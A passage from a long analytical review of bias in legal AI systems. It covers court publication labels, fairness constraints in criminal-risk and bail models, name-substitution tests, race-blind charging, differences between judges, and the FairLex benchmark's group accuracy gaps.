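Both results could be right. Varsava's score includes citations from the circuit that issued the opinion, where later panels must follow a published opinion whoever wrote it. Szmer and colleagues counted only citations that judges were free to leave out, so a preference for some authors would show up more clearly in their counts.

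The controls also differ. Szmer and colleagues controlled for the thoroughness of opinions, and they cite evidence that women and judges of colour do more than others to justify their rulings. If that extra work earns enough citations to offset a bias, a comparison without this control would show no shortfall in citations. A label based on citation counts would then appear unbiased, even though some judges had done more work for the same score.

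Neither study can establish a cause, because neither varied who wrote the opinions. Without controls, Varsava found no significant link between publication and the author's sex or race. The gaps appeared only in comparisons within the same circuit. Comparing within circuits is sensible, but an unmeasured difference between the cases could still explain the gaps.

Such a difference most likely arises from the choice of author. Circuits assign cases to panels more or less at random, but the presiding judge usually decides who writes the opinion. Varsava cites Tillman and Hinkle's study of decisions from 2012, which found that male and white presiding judges were more likely to assign the opinions that ended up unpublished to judges unlike themselves.

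Whether a classifier's label is biased depends on which explanation is right. If presiding judges give women the routine cases, that is unfair to the women, but the label is accurate because routine cases are less important. If panels set a higher bar for publishing women's opinions, important cases go unmarked and the label is biased. In that case, the women's opinions that are published should be better than average and attract more citations. Varsava found slightly higher scores for published opinions by women and Black judges, and regards this as limited support for a higher bar.

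### Could the effect reach litigants?

These results cast doubt on importance labels elsewhere only by inference. The evidence concerns American judges, and a court that chooses its leading decisions differently may not have the same gaps. Still, both Swiss labels depend on which decisions the court selects as leading, so a selection biased in the way Varsava's results suggest would distort both.

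The evidence also concerns judges, not the people whose cases are in the queue. A prioritisation model ranks cases before judgment, without information about who will write the opinion. If female and male judges wrote opinions in the same mix of cases, and the publication gap were the same in every subject, the bias would lower the publication rate equally across the docket. The labels would be less accurate, but the bias would not cause the model to rank any kind of case lower.

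The effect could extend to litigants if judges specialise. Suppose that pension and tax cases are equally important, and that women write 60% of the pension opinions and 20% of the tax opinions. With Varsava's average gap of 4.2 points, the court's publication rate would be about 1.7 percentage points lower for pension opinions than for tax opinions. A model trained on the publication record would rank pension cases slightly lower, so both men and women with pension cases would wait longer. If one group brought most of the pension cases, it would bear most of the delay.

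An effect of 1.7 points is small. It would be about 8 points if the division of work were the same but the gap were as large as the Sixth Circuit's for Black judges, and that could move many cases down a list. Judges do specialise to some extent, as Varsava cites evidence that federal appeals judges who knew the sentencing guidelines well were more likely to write the opinions on them. The effect could be stronger in a court whose judges sit in departments divided by area of law.

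Even without specialisation, the gap may vary by subject. In Varsava's data, it was 7.3 points for women in civil rights cases but 2.2 in prisoners' petitions, where it was not clearly distinguishable from chance. A model trained on these labels could therefore slightly underrate civil rights cases, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Correcting the record

The most direct remedy is to change how courts create the label. Varsava proposes replacing words like "importance" with concrete rules, such as publishing every decision that reverses a lower court, includes a dissent or separate opinion, or applies a statute for the first time. Panels would also have to give a reason for not publishing. These rules would leave less room for bias, but they define importance more narrowly and could miss a unanimous decision that affirms the lower court but still changes the law.

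Varsava also supports Dean Morande's proposal for committees to review a sample of unpublished decisions, and suggests withholding the names of the judges who wrote them. Developers could use the committees' choices to check the original labels, but not to find out whether presiding judges had assigned the important cases unfairly.

None of this helps with old cases, which supply the training data. A developer could add a few points to the scores of past opinions by women and Black judges to offset the estimated gap. This would make the labels more accurate if the gap exists because their opinions face a higher bar for publication. But if these judges are assigned more routine cases, the correction would train the model to rate some routine cases as important.

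### A "typical" judge and a "fair" judge

Another approach constrains the model without changing the labels. In *Identifying biases in legal data*, Sargent and Weber (2021) tried this on criminal cases from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. For narcotics and theft cases, they looked at whether the defendant ended up with a lesser charge and whether a judge granted release before trial without payment. The four datasets ranged from about 12,000 to 35,000 cases.

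They first trained an ordinary classifier on the past decisions and called it the "typical" judge. They then trained "fair" judges on the same data, each of which had to satisfy one of three standards: demographic parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity. The inputs included the charge, the defendant's age, the police agency and the judge, but not race or sex. They measured bias in the data as the difference between the typical judge and the fair judges.

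On average the constraints reduced the gaps between groups, but reducing one gap sometimes widened another. In one test on charge reductions in narcotics cases, the typical judge had a demographic parity difference of 6.8 points. Requiring demographic parity cut this to 0.2 points, but the gap in true-positive rates rose from 1.4 points to 9.1. Even the equal opportunity constraint, which is meant to reduce the gap in true-positive rates, widened it to 4.5 points when Sargent and Weber tried the model on new cases.

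They got the best results by combining equalised odds with balanced data, which they produced by discarding cases until both outcomes were equally common. In one test on release in theft cases, the three gaps they measured fell from 7.9–10.8 points to 1.3 or less. They conclude that the over-representation of Black men in the data contributes significantly to the bias. But they balanced the outcomes, not the groups, so this doesn't test that explanation directly.

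The larger difficulty is that the fair judge is trained on the same record as the typical judge, and equalised odds assumes that record is correct. Differences between an equalised-odds judge and the typical judge therefore show how unevenly the typical judge's errors are distributed across groups, but not whether the original decisions were fair. The demographic parity judge responds to differences in the decisions themselves, but it treats all of them as unjustified.

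Sargent and Weber intended their method to find bias, not to decide cases, and they did not measure accuracy. Anyone who wanted to use a fair judge to rank cases would need to know how many correct decisions would be lost.

### The accuracy cost of fairness

Critics of fairness constraints usually say that they make a model less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that whether they do depends on what the recorded outcome measures. Their main example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending.

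Nobody can observe all reoffending, so developers use rearrest instead. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite extensive evidence that police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. In one set of figures, Black people made up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who used illegal drugs. As a result, a model that predicts rearrest perfectly will overstate the risk that Black people will reoffend. A constraint that makes the model worse at predicting rearrest may still make the model better, or no worse, at predicting reoffending.

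They also argue that models can increase a bias in the data. Using three methods for estimating causal effects, they found that COMPAS gave Black people risk scores 12% to 19% higher than those of other people with similar recorded characteristics. The COMPAS model is secret, so they trained a standard classifier on its scores. By their calculation, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the classifier's predictions.

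They then added fairness constraints and compared the predictions with two years of rearrest records. The table below is based on their counts. Each comparison had its own unconstrained model, so the two unconstrained models differ slightly.

| | Unconstrained | With demographic parity | Unconstrained | With equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people rated low risk (of 621) | 403 | 607 | 325 | 465 |
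| Others rated low risk (of 623) | 541 | 614 | 488 | 560 |
| Black people rated high risk but not rearrested | 63 | 2 | 96 | 27 |
| Black people rated low risk but rearrested | 107 | 250 | 62 | 133 |
| Predictions that matched the rearrest record, Black people | 72.6% | 59.4% | 74.6% | 74.2% |
| Predictions that matched the rearrest record, others | 75.8% | 72.4% | 78.5% | 77.5% |

The equalised odds results support their case better than the argument about biased arrests does. The model wrongly rated far fewer Black people as high risk, and its accuracy hardly changed, even when measured against the rearrest record. This agrees with a point they take from Black and colleagues, that a prediction problem nearly always has several equally accurate models, some less discriminatory than others. However, the model also failed to rate as high risk 71 more Black people whom police later rearrested.

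The demographic parity model is much harder to defend. It made the groups equal by rating 98% of Black people and 99% of others low risk. This removed nearly all the wrongful high-risk ratings, but a court could not use such a model to set priorities because nearly every case would be in the same category.

Critics of fairness constraints, including Corbett-Davies and colleagues, accept that arrest data are biased but argue that the constraints sacrifice some public safety. They attribute part of the racial difference in scores to prior arrests, which help predict reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that prior arrests result from policing and that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes.

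If nobody can measure reoffending, neither critics nor supporters of a constraint can show whether it makes predictions better or worse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a constraint might overcorrect, but they say it doesn't reduce safety if the correction is no larger than about the amount of bias in the arrest data. But a demographic parity constraint closes the whole gap between the groups, whatever caused it, without any estimate of that bias.

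The figures give some idea of how much bias would be needed for accuracy not to suffer. Compared with the unconstrained model, the demographic parity model rated 204 more Black people low risk, and police rearrested 143 of them. At least half of the 204 must really have been low risk for the model to be as accurate. If all 61 who were not rearrested were low risk, then at least 41 of the 143 who were rearrested (29%) must have been too. That could be true if many of the arrests were wrongful or for minor offences, since the tool is supposed to help judges assess the danger of violent crime. But it is not obviously true, and we can't tell from the rearrest record. Some of the 61 may also have committed crimes that the police never discovered.

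A simpler version of the argument applies to labels that record a human decision. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, which trained a model on lenders' past mortgage decisions. A fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy, measured as agreement with the lenders' decisions, fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 for Black applicants. According to the study, those decisions were biased against Black applicants, so some of the loss in accuracy was intended. Some could also come from approving loans that borrowers would not have repaid, but the approval record cannot show this.

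Publication labels have the same weakness, so a ranking model that agreed less often with a court's past choices would not necessarily be worse at recognising important cases. But a court can reread its unpublished opinions, whereas nobody can observe the past crimes that led to no arrest. The court could estimate its own bias and correct by that amount, instead of forcing the groups to be equal. It would need its own estimate because using the national average could do harm. Raising women's publication rate by the average gap of 4.2 points would roughly close the gap in the Third Circuit, leave about two-thirds of the Sixth Circuit's gap, and widen women's advantage in the Fifth from 6.4 points to 10.6.

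## Bail decisions in India: does changing a name change the prediction?

A name-substitution test works even if the recorded labels are wrong, because if changing only the name in the file changes the prediction, the name must have caused the difference.

Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, tested a model on bail applications from Uttar Pradesh, a mostly Hindu state in northern India. They trained it to predict whether the court would grant bail, then exchanged Hindu and Muslim names. The model predicts judgments rather than prioritising cases.

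### Reducing a case to seven features

The team drew 10,000 cases at random from a collection of more than 900,000 court documents in Hindi. The courts had granted bail in 36% of the cases and denied it in 64%. The team used the section on the facts and arguments and left out the judge's summary because it might reveal the result.

They then sorted the text into 85 topics using a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. A language model assigned each topic a category of crime, such as theft or murder. For each case, they took the two best-fitting topics and kept three keywords from the first, two from the second, and the crime category of each. They trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, to predict bail from these seven features. They chose a decision tree because people can inspect how it reaches a prediction, but they don't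 report how often its predictions were right.

Names entered the model through the keywords. In one example, the keywords were "Mohammad" and the words for cow slaughter, cattle, recovered and bore. The keywords describe a whole topic, so the name may not be the applicant's. None of the seven features shows whether it belongs to the accused, the victim or a witness.

### Counting the flips

Girhepuje and colleagues took cases with a Hindu or Muslim name among the keywords, such as Kishore or Abdul, and replaced it with other names from both communities. They published counts for 11 murder cases in which the tree had predicted that the court would deny bail, and for three dowry cases in which it had predicted that the court would grant it. The totals are:

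| | Cases | Change in the prediction | Changes with Hindu names | Changes with Muslim names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 11 | From denied to granted | 69 | 53 |
| Dowry | 3 | From granted to denied | 22 | 13 |

The team concluded that the tree favours Hindus in murder cases but is biased against them in dowry cases, because it associates dowry offences more with Hindus.

Neither conclusion is reliable, because the team doesn't say how many names of each kind it tried. Hindu names caused more changes in both directions, as we would expect if the list of Hindu names was longer. In any one case, at most 13 Hindu names and 9 Muslim names changed the prediction. If the lists contained only 13 and 9 names, Hindu names changed 48% of the murder predictions and Muslim names changed 54%, which reverses the finding. The dowry result would still hold, at 56% against 48%, but it comes from only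 three cases.

All 14 predictions changed at least once with a Hindu name and at least once with a Muslim name, so a different name from the same community as the original was enough to change each one. The tree's predictions therefore seem to depend partly on individual names, and not only on the religion they suggest. A better test would first measure how often the prediction changes when one Hindu name replaces another, and then check whether it changes more often when a Muslim name replaces a Hindu one.

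The team also measured how much swapping Hindu and Muslim names changed the predicted probability that the court would deny bail. The overall gap was 0.237, or about 24 percentage points. It was 0.48 for theft and 0.38 for dowry, but only 0.071 for murder and 0.054 for drugs. They call this a departure from demographic parity, although the test compares the same cases under different names rather than prediction rates for two real groups. They don't say which community the gap favours, and the figure may average shifts in both directions. Even so, a model should not be used in court if changing a name can shift its predictions in theft cases by 48 points.

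A flip is good evidence about the model but weak evidence about the judges. Girhepuje and colleagues stress that their results do not indicate bias in the Indian judicial system, and suggest that the tree may have had more cases involving Hindus to learn from. The tree could also link a name to the outcome of a particular offence. If courts often denied bail in cow slaughter cases, whoever the applicant was, and "Mohammad" often appeared in those files, the tree could learn to associate the name with denial. It might then rate a Muslim accused of theft as less likely to get bail, even if the judges had treated everyone alike. Conversely, a model that never receives names will pass the test, however biased the decisions it learned from.

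### Debt cases under eight different names

A test in Los Angeles had a very different result. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant for staff who review debt cases in which the defendant has not responded (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). The court can give the creditor a default judgment in these cases only if the paperwork meets certain requirements. Staff receive up to 30,000 such requests a year and have about four minutes for each. The team audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it and another 10% should have led to a smaller award.

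The assistant uses the language model GPT-4.1 to check seven requirements, such as whether the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. The model first extracts quotes and tables from the filings, and the software confirms that they appear in the originals. After that check, the model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with citations that staff can check. The assistant doesn't put cases in order, but its flags influence how much scrutiny each case gets.

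For the fairness test, Worledge and colleagues replaced the defendant's name throughout the files of 155 cases. They ran each case eight times, with names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white women and men, and compared the assistant's accuracy on the same case under different names. Accuracy differed most between women's and men's names, by an average of 0.0076, or less than one percentage point. The largest average difference between two racial groups was 0.0060. A statistical test ruled out average differences of two percentage points or more in either direction. This is stronger evidence than a finding of "no significant difference", which can mean only that the sample was too small.

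But equal accuracy does not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose that in every 100 checks per group, the assistant missed five defects for Black defendants and wrongly reported five for white defendants. Its accuracy would be the same for both groups, but the Black defendants would be worse off, because a missed defect can leave someone with a judgment that the court should have refused. The team could check for this with the same runs by comparing how often the assistant flags a case under each name.

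Worledge and colleagues think the assistant had little room for bias because it answers narrow factual questions and ties its answers to quoted evidence. That is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways. The Indian tree learned from past bail decisions, while the Los Angeles team wrote the assistant's instructions by hand and judged its answers against new labels from at least three law students per case. The team avoided the court's own decisions because staff had made them under time pressure. The test can't separate the effect of narrow questions from the effect of better labels.

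They also warn that addresses and transaction patterns might introduce bias, and leave that question to future work. The assistant needs to see the address, because one of the seven requirements is that the evidence supports the debtor's last known address. The test also covered the assistant alone. In a separate experiment, law students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who worked without it, but the team didn't test whether a defendant's name affected how readily the students accepted its recommendations.

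### Hiding names from prosecutors

If a name can change a decision, an obvious remedy is masking, which replaces names and other cues with neutral tags before anyone reads the file. Developers can mask the text that a classifier receives, as Chalkidis and colleagues did with cases from Strasbourg. This is different from removing group information inside the model. In race-blind charging, software masks police reports before prosecutors read them and decide whether to charge a suspect.

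Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, tried this in the district attorney's office of a large American county. Their software masked mentions of race, physical descriptions such as hair and eye colour, locations, and people's names, including those of police officers, whose postings a prosecutor might remember. It used numbered tags such as "[Victim 1]" so that a reader could still follow who did what.

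Prosecutors made a preliminary decision from the masked report. A day or two later, they saw the full file, including any photographs or video, and made the final decision. If they changed their minds, they had to explain why.

To test how much information about race remained, the team asked a colleague to guess from masked reports whether a suspect was Black. They scored the guesses by AUC, the probability that a reader gives a random case with a Black suspect a higher likelihood of having one than a random case without a Black suspect. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The colleague scored 0.65 when judging reports one at a time and 0.70 when choosing between two. A model given only the alleged crime scored 0.63, so for that reader the masking hid nearly as much as it practically could. But another model scored 0.75 on the masked reports, so an experienced prosecutor might also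 have noticed cues that the colleague missed.

Prosecutors completed over 400 masked reviews in the pilot and eventually charged 57% of those cases, compared with 52% of the others. After adjusting for the type of crime, the prosecutor and other factors, the team found no significant effect. The adjusted odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with masking (confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4), so masking could still have a fairly large effect in either direction.

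There was also little bias to remove. The team had found no significant difference in charging rates between Black or Hispanic suspects and comparable white suspects in the six years before the pilot. The least reassuring result is for Hispanic suspects, whom prosecutors charged in 68% of the masked cases and 51% of the others. This difference was no longer significant after the adjustments, and the team had identified Hispanic suspects partly by surname. Assignment to masking was not fully random, because a supervisor could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the masked review.

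The second review also limits what masking can achieve. In 144 of 416 cases, or 35%, the final decision differed from the preliminary one. Prosecutors had good reasons to look at the full evidence, but by then they could also see the suspect's name and perhaps their face. A written explanation may discourage biased changes but can't prevent them.

### What the California law leaves visible

According to Computational Policy Lab's *Blind charging*, pilots in San Francisco and Yolo County led California to require race-blind charging across the state by 2025. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) developed a newer tool for the purpose and evaluated it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. Prosecutors used the tool for at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Of the state's 58 counties, 29 reported using it, 17 used something else, five admitted not complying with the law, and seven did not reply.

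The law requires prosecutors' offices to mask race or ethnicity, names, and skin colour. The tool left at least one of these visible in 3.3% of 1,067 test police narratives from across the United States. Counting locations as well, its first version had left a cue visible in 30.0%, partly because it overlooked abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. After the team corrected the tool's instructions, this fell to 6.7%. These figures may slightly overstate the improvement, because the team used the same narratives to find the mistakes and to measure the result.

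Walia and colleagues then estimated how well a reader could tell white from non-white suspects within a county if the masking worked perfectly:

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole narrative | 0.821 |
| What remains after the masking required by law | 0.702 |
| What remains after the tool's additional masking | 0.627 |
| Alleged offence and other basic information only | 0.529 |

The additional masking covers locations and more physical features, such as hairstyles. The law removes about 41% of the racial information in a narrative and the tool removes about 66%, measured from the 0.529 that a prosecutor could reach anyway. The team deliberately left some cues in place. For example, it kept victims' own words, which may reveal a dialect, because a prosecutor needs to know exactly what the victim said.

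Better masking does not necessarily lead to fairer decisions. Walia and colleagues point out that where most suspects come from one disadvantaged group, prosecutors may assume that every masked suspect does, and treat them all more harshly. A randomised trial should provide better evidence than the pilot. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors’ Decisions Race-Blind?* describes a plan to include up to a dozen offices in Missouri, Washington and California. Walia and colleagues say the trial has finished but don't give its results.

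### When the pattern comes from the judge

Masking the parties does not remove disparities between judges, and the outcome of a case can depend on who decides it. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied this in French appeal court rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law gives judges wide discretion in these cases. The data covered 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases.

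Zambrano used a language model to extract facts such as the child's wishes, each parent's request, any history of abuse, and whether the parents lived near each other. Zambrano then trained a separate model on the rulings of each of the 13 judges who had made more than 300, and a general model on the 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. The best single-judge model had a macro-F1 of 92.85, compared with 82.63 for the general model, although the general model had far more training data.

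Single-judge models did not always have this advantage. In two rounds of tests with random forests, nine and then eleven of the 13 beat the general model. Zambrano tested each model on rulings by the judge or judges it was trained on, so some may have scored higher because those judges' cases were easier to predict. The test sets were also small, with only 63 rulings for one of the best-performing models. Zambrano also tested the models on other judges' cases, which is a better check, and reports that the patterns did not transfer.

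Other researchers have found similar signs. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted models to individual judges and found that one judge's models did not explain the decisions of two others, although some judges seemed to reason alike. Zambrano also describes a 2020 study by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, who predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone.

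Rulings also differ between courts. In Zambrano's data, judges placed children with their fathers in 25.5% of rulings in Caen but only 16.3% in Paris, with over 1,500 rulings from each. The families may have differed, or more fathers may have asked for custody in Caen. Whatever the cause, a model that can distinguish the courts will learn the difference and predict a lower chance that a father in Paris will have his children placed with him.

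Zambrano replaced the judges' names with ordinary French words to comply with French law, which forbids using the names to analyse, compare or predict how judges decide. Offenders face up to five years in prison. The words hid who the judges were but still showed which rulings came from the same judge, so a model could learn from each judge's rulings as a group.

### Asylum claims and the judges who hear them

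A judge's habits can become linked to a protected characteristic if some groups appear before that judge more often. Suppose one judge refuses most claims and hears most of the claims from one country. A model trained on the results will learn that people from that country usually lose, even if the judge treats every nationality alike. Swapping the names might not reveal this, because the model could base its prediction on the country instead.

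Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, examined 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022, of which 27.1% granted protection. According to Zambrano, they found that the date and the judge's identity were better predictors than legal factors such as the grounds for persecution. Their model had an F1 score of 89.8 on the whole dataset and 93.8 on a subset of 592 decisions by six judges, three with low grant rates and three with high ones.

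They also found that children and LGBTQIA+ claimants came disproportionately before the low-grant judges. Results were 20% better for children and 54% better for LGBTQIA+ claimants with the high-grant judges. Zambrano takes this as evidence that the outcome depends more on the luck of which judge hears the claim than on its merits.

Much of that gap results from how Barale and colleagues chose the judges. The three low-grant judges refused all 212 of their claims, and the other three granted 165 of 380, or 43%. Any group would therefore do better before the high-grant judges. If the reported gains are in percentage points, children gained less than the average claimant and LGBTQIA+ claimants gained somewhat more. The higher F1 score is also unsurprising, because anyone who knew that three of the judges always refused could predict all of those judges' decisions.

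The finding about who appears before which judge is more troubling, but it needs evidence from more than six judges. Barale and colleagues warn that a disparity is unfair only if legitimate factors cannot explain it. For example, judges may specialise or receive different kinds of claims. The public dataset is also incomplete, so it may over-represent some judges and groups.

Asylum cases also show why masking can't be a general solution. Under the Refugee Convention, people can qualify for protection if they face persecution for their race, religion or nationality, among other reasons. Masking these details would remove the basis of their claim.

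Comparing judges who could have heard the same case isolates the judge's influence more convincingly. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) does this for US immigration courts. For each case, it estimates the probability that the assigned judge would grant asylum and the probability that an alternate judge at the same court would. The models account for the claimant's nationality and language, among other things. The comparison will still mislead if judges receive cases that differ in ways the data doesn't record.

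### If the ranking also chooses the judge

Some proposals for prioritisation would also affect who hears a case. Stern and colleagues, for example, suggested that the Swiss court could assign more experienced judges to the cases the model ranks as critical. If judges differ in how they decide, an error in the ranking can change the result as well as the waiting time.

Suppose groups A and B each bring 1,000 equally strong claims. One judge grants 10% of claims and another grants 40%, and both treat the two groups alike. If the ranking sends 70% of A's claims and 30% of B's to the stricter judge, A will win 190 cases and B will win 310. A name-substitution test on either judge's decisions would show no bias. Masking the names before the hearing would not help, because the disparity arises earlier, when the court allocates the cases.

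The allocation would also distort future training data. In the new record, A would win 19% of its claims and B 31%. A model trained on that record to predict success would learn to rate A's claims as weaker if some feature, such as the region or the type of claim, was a proxy for the group. If the court sent low-rated claims to the stricter judge, even more of A's claims could go there after the next ranking.

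The simplest protection is to use the ranking to schedule cases but assign judges at random. In the example, random allocation would give both groups a success rate of about 25%. A court that wants experienced judges for difficult cases could draw at random from those judges, though a biased ranking would still affect whose cases reached them. Auditors would need a record of each case's score, its judge and the groups involved to check whether the ranking was sending one group to stricter judges.

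Random allocation would also produce better training data. A developer could estimate how each available judge would probably decide a case, then use the average as the prediction, so that no group's score depended on which judges had heard its cases. This works only if several judges have heard each kind of case. If one judge has heard every claim from a particular country, a developer can't tell from the data whether the claims were weak or the judge was strict.

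## FairLex: unequal accuracy across groups in four legal systems

The studies of bail, debt and custody cases each used their own data and their own test, so it is hard to compare their results. A benchmark makes this easier, because every researcher works with the same cases, tasks and measures. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, published one for fairness in legal text processing. (Chalkidis also led the 2019 study of importance scores at the European Court of Human Rights.)

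None of the benchmark's four tasks is prioritisation. Three are forms of legal judgment prediction, and the American one sorts cases by subject:

| Source | Cases | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | About 11,000 | Which articles of the Convention the state violated, if any | Respondent state (Central and Eastern Europe, or elsewhere); applicant's gender; applicant's age |
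| US Supreme Court | 9,262 | Which of 14 subject areas the case concerns | Type of respondent; liberal or conservative decision |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | Over 85,000 | Whether the court approved or dismissed the request | Language; region; area of law |
| Chinese criminal courts | About 100,000 | Length of the prison sentence, in six bands | Defendant's gender; region |

Of the attributes FairLex compares, only gender and age are clearly protected characteristics. Region and language can act as proxies for nationality or ethnic origin. Whether a decision was liberal or conservative describes the outcome rather than the parties, so it isn't known until the case is decided.

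For the European cases, the team worked out the applicant's gender from words such as "he", "Mrs" or "husband" in the facts, and age from the year of birth. Of the 9,000 training cases, 3,306 were left with gender unknown, and many of these had several applicants. The models still learned from these cases, but the published scores leave out the unknown group.

### Fairness as equal accuracy

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) defines group fairness as dividing people by a sensitive attribute and requiring a chosen statistic to be equal across the groups. Chalkidis and colleagues chose accuracy, measured by macro-F1. They considered it more important that a model work equally well for everyone than that each group supply the same amount of training data.

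The benchmark summarises the differences as group disparity, the standard deviation of the groups' scores:

GD = √[ (1/G) × Σ (F_g − F̄)² ]

Here F_g is the macro-F1 for group g, F̄ is the average over the groups, and G is the number of groups. With two groups, the disparity is half the gap between their scores.

As with the debt-case assistant that Worledge and colleagues tested, equal accuracy does not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose that groups A and B each bring 1,000 appeals, and the court approves 500 from each. The model's only errors are predicting approval for 100 of A's failed appeals and dismissal for 100 of B's approved ones. Its macro-F1 is 89.9 for both groups, but it predicts approval for 60% of A's appeals and 40% of B's. If the court first heard the appeals predicted to win approval, B's would wait longer on average.

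Macro-F1 can also differ between groups when the error rates are the same. Suppose a model finds 80% of the positive cases in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the negative ones, so its equalised odds difference is zero. If half of group A's cases are positive but only a tenth of group B's are, macro-F1 is 85.0 for A and 76.5 for B. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the same problem more generally, noting that a model can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once.

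Chalkidis and colleagues reject "equal odds" as an alternative, arguing that it often conflicts with the rule of law. But they describe it as courts ruling alike for men and women on similar facts, or ruling in favour of each group half the time. The standard that Hardt and colleagues defined compares error rates instead, so the objection doesn't seem to apply to it.

### How large the gaps were

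The team trained a small language model for each dataset, with further pre-training on the legal texts in that dataset. With ordinary training, the best and worst groups scored as follows:

| Data and attribute | Best group (macro-F1) | Worst group (macro-F1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, respondent state | Central and Eastern Europe, 70.2 | Elsewhere, 48.7 | 21.5 |
| Europe, gender | Women, 60.6 | Men, 54.4 | 6.2 |
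| Europe, age | 36 to 65, 59.7 | 35 or under, 46.2 | 13.5 |
| US, type of respondent | Organisations, 81.1 | Individuals, 74.9 | 6.2 |
| US, direction of decision | Conservative, 80.8 | Liberal, 76.2 | 4.6 |
| Switzerland, language | French, 70.6 | Italian, 65.2 | 5.4 |
| Switzerland, area of law | Criminal, 83.4 | Public, 56.9 | 26.5 |
| Switzerland, region | Eastern Switzerland, 73.6 | Federal authorities, 63.9 | 9.7 |
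| China, gender | Men, 60.3 | Women, 60.1 | 0.2 |
| China, region | Beijing, 66.8 | Sichuan, 56.4 | 10.4 |

Some of the published figures conflict. In the text, Chalkidis and colleagues give the European gender gap as 16.2 points, but the scores in their table differ by 6.2. The smaller figure must be right, because their separate comparison of training methods reports an average of 57.5 and a disparity of 3.1, which also gives a gap of 6.2. The text also repeats the Chinese regional scores, 66.8 and 56.4, as if they were the Swiss ones.

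The gap between European states is large, but its size is less certain. In the comparison of training methods, the ordinary model has an average score of 53.2 and a worst score of 44.9, which implies a gap of about 17 points instead of 21.5.

The largest gap is between areas of Swiss law. The paper cites an earlier suggestion that Swiss criminal case law is more uniform, which would make criminal cases easier to predict. The court's public-law cases include some immigration disputes, so the low score for public law can affect foreign nationals even though the dataset doesn't record nationality.

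The team also checked whether the difficulty of public law explained the regional gap in the Swiss cases, since public law made up 42% of cases from federal authorities and 27% of those from Eastern Switzerland. They concluded that it did not, because the gap remained when they compared cases within the same area of law.

But the gaps varied greatly in size, and one reversed direction. In public law, French-language cases scored only 1.2 points higher than Italian ones (57.4 against 56.2), while in criminal law they scored 13.0 points higher (82.4 against 69.4). The overall language gap of 5.4 points therefore understates the gap for Italian-language criminal cases. Among applicants to the European Court of Human Rights, those aged 35 or under scored lower than the middle age group in cases against Central and Eastern European states, but higher in cases against other states.

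### Three suspected causes

The obvious explanation is under-representation, since a model has less to learn from when a group has few cases. This fits the Italian-language cases, which made up 5% of the Swiss training data, and the youngest European applicants, who made up 14%. But by the team's count, the smallest group did worst for only four of the ten attributes. (Chinese women would make a fifth, by 0.2 points.)

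Groups with more training cases did not always get better results. Women brought about a quarter of the European training cases in which the applicant's gender was known, yet the model did better on their cases than on men's. Public law was the largest area in the Swiss data but had the lowest score. This agrees with experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, in which removing most of the women from a dataset did much less harm than mislabelling them.

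Another possible cause is drift, a change in the mix of outcomes between the training and test years. Drift did not match the gaps well either. In the European data, it was greatest for applicants over 65, but the model did worst on the youngest group.

The remaining possible explanation is that some groups have more cases with the label the model finds hardest to predict, which would lower their scores. FairLex calculated the share of each group's test cases that had this label. By respondent state, it was 57% for European states outside the centre and east, and 7% for central and eastern European states. The share differed clearly between groups for three attributes. FairLex counted two of them as fitting this explanation, but in its table only respondent state does. For the direction of US decisions, conservative cases had a larger share than liberal ones (17% against 8%) but also a better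 score.

The hardest label in the European data may well be "no violation", though Chalkidis and colleagues don't say which it is. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of the Court's cases, found that language models lean towards predicting a violation, which gives this some support. Chalkidis and colleagues grouped the states mainly by their classification in EuroVoc, the EU's thesaurus, and note that the Court finds violations disproportionately often in the Central and Eastern European group. Cases without a violation should therefore be more common in the other group.

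If that is the explanation, the model's errors in cases against Western European states would mostly overestimate the applicant's chances. A court that gave priority to likely violations would then hear some of those applicants too early. Their group would benefit even though its predictions were less accurate, so an auditor would need to know the direction of the errors as well as their number.

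### Training methods meant to close the gaps

A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all N cases in a batch, the small set of cases that the model learns from at each step:

L = (1/N) × Σ L_i

A group with few cases contributes little to this average, so the model can do badly on that group without making the average much worse. Chalkidis and colleagues tested five ways to change this.

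**Balanced sampling** puts the same number of cases from each group into every batch. It corrects the imbalance in numbers but adds no information. With the Swiss data, each Italian case would appear in training about 12 times as often as each German one. The other four methods also use balanced sampling, but they change the loss as well.

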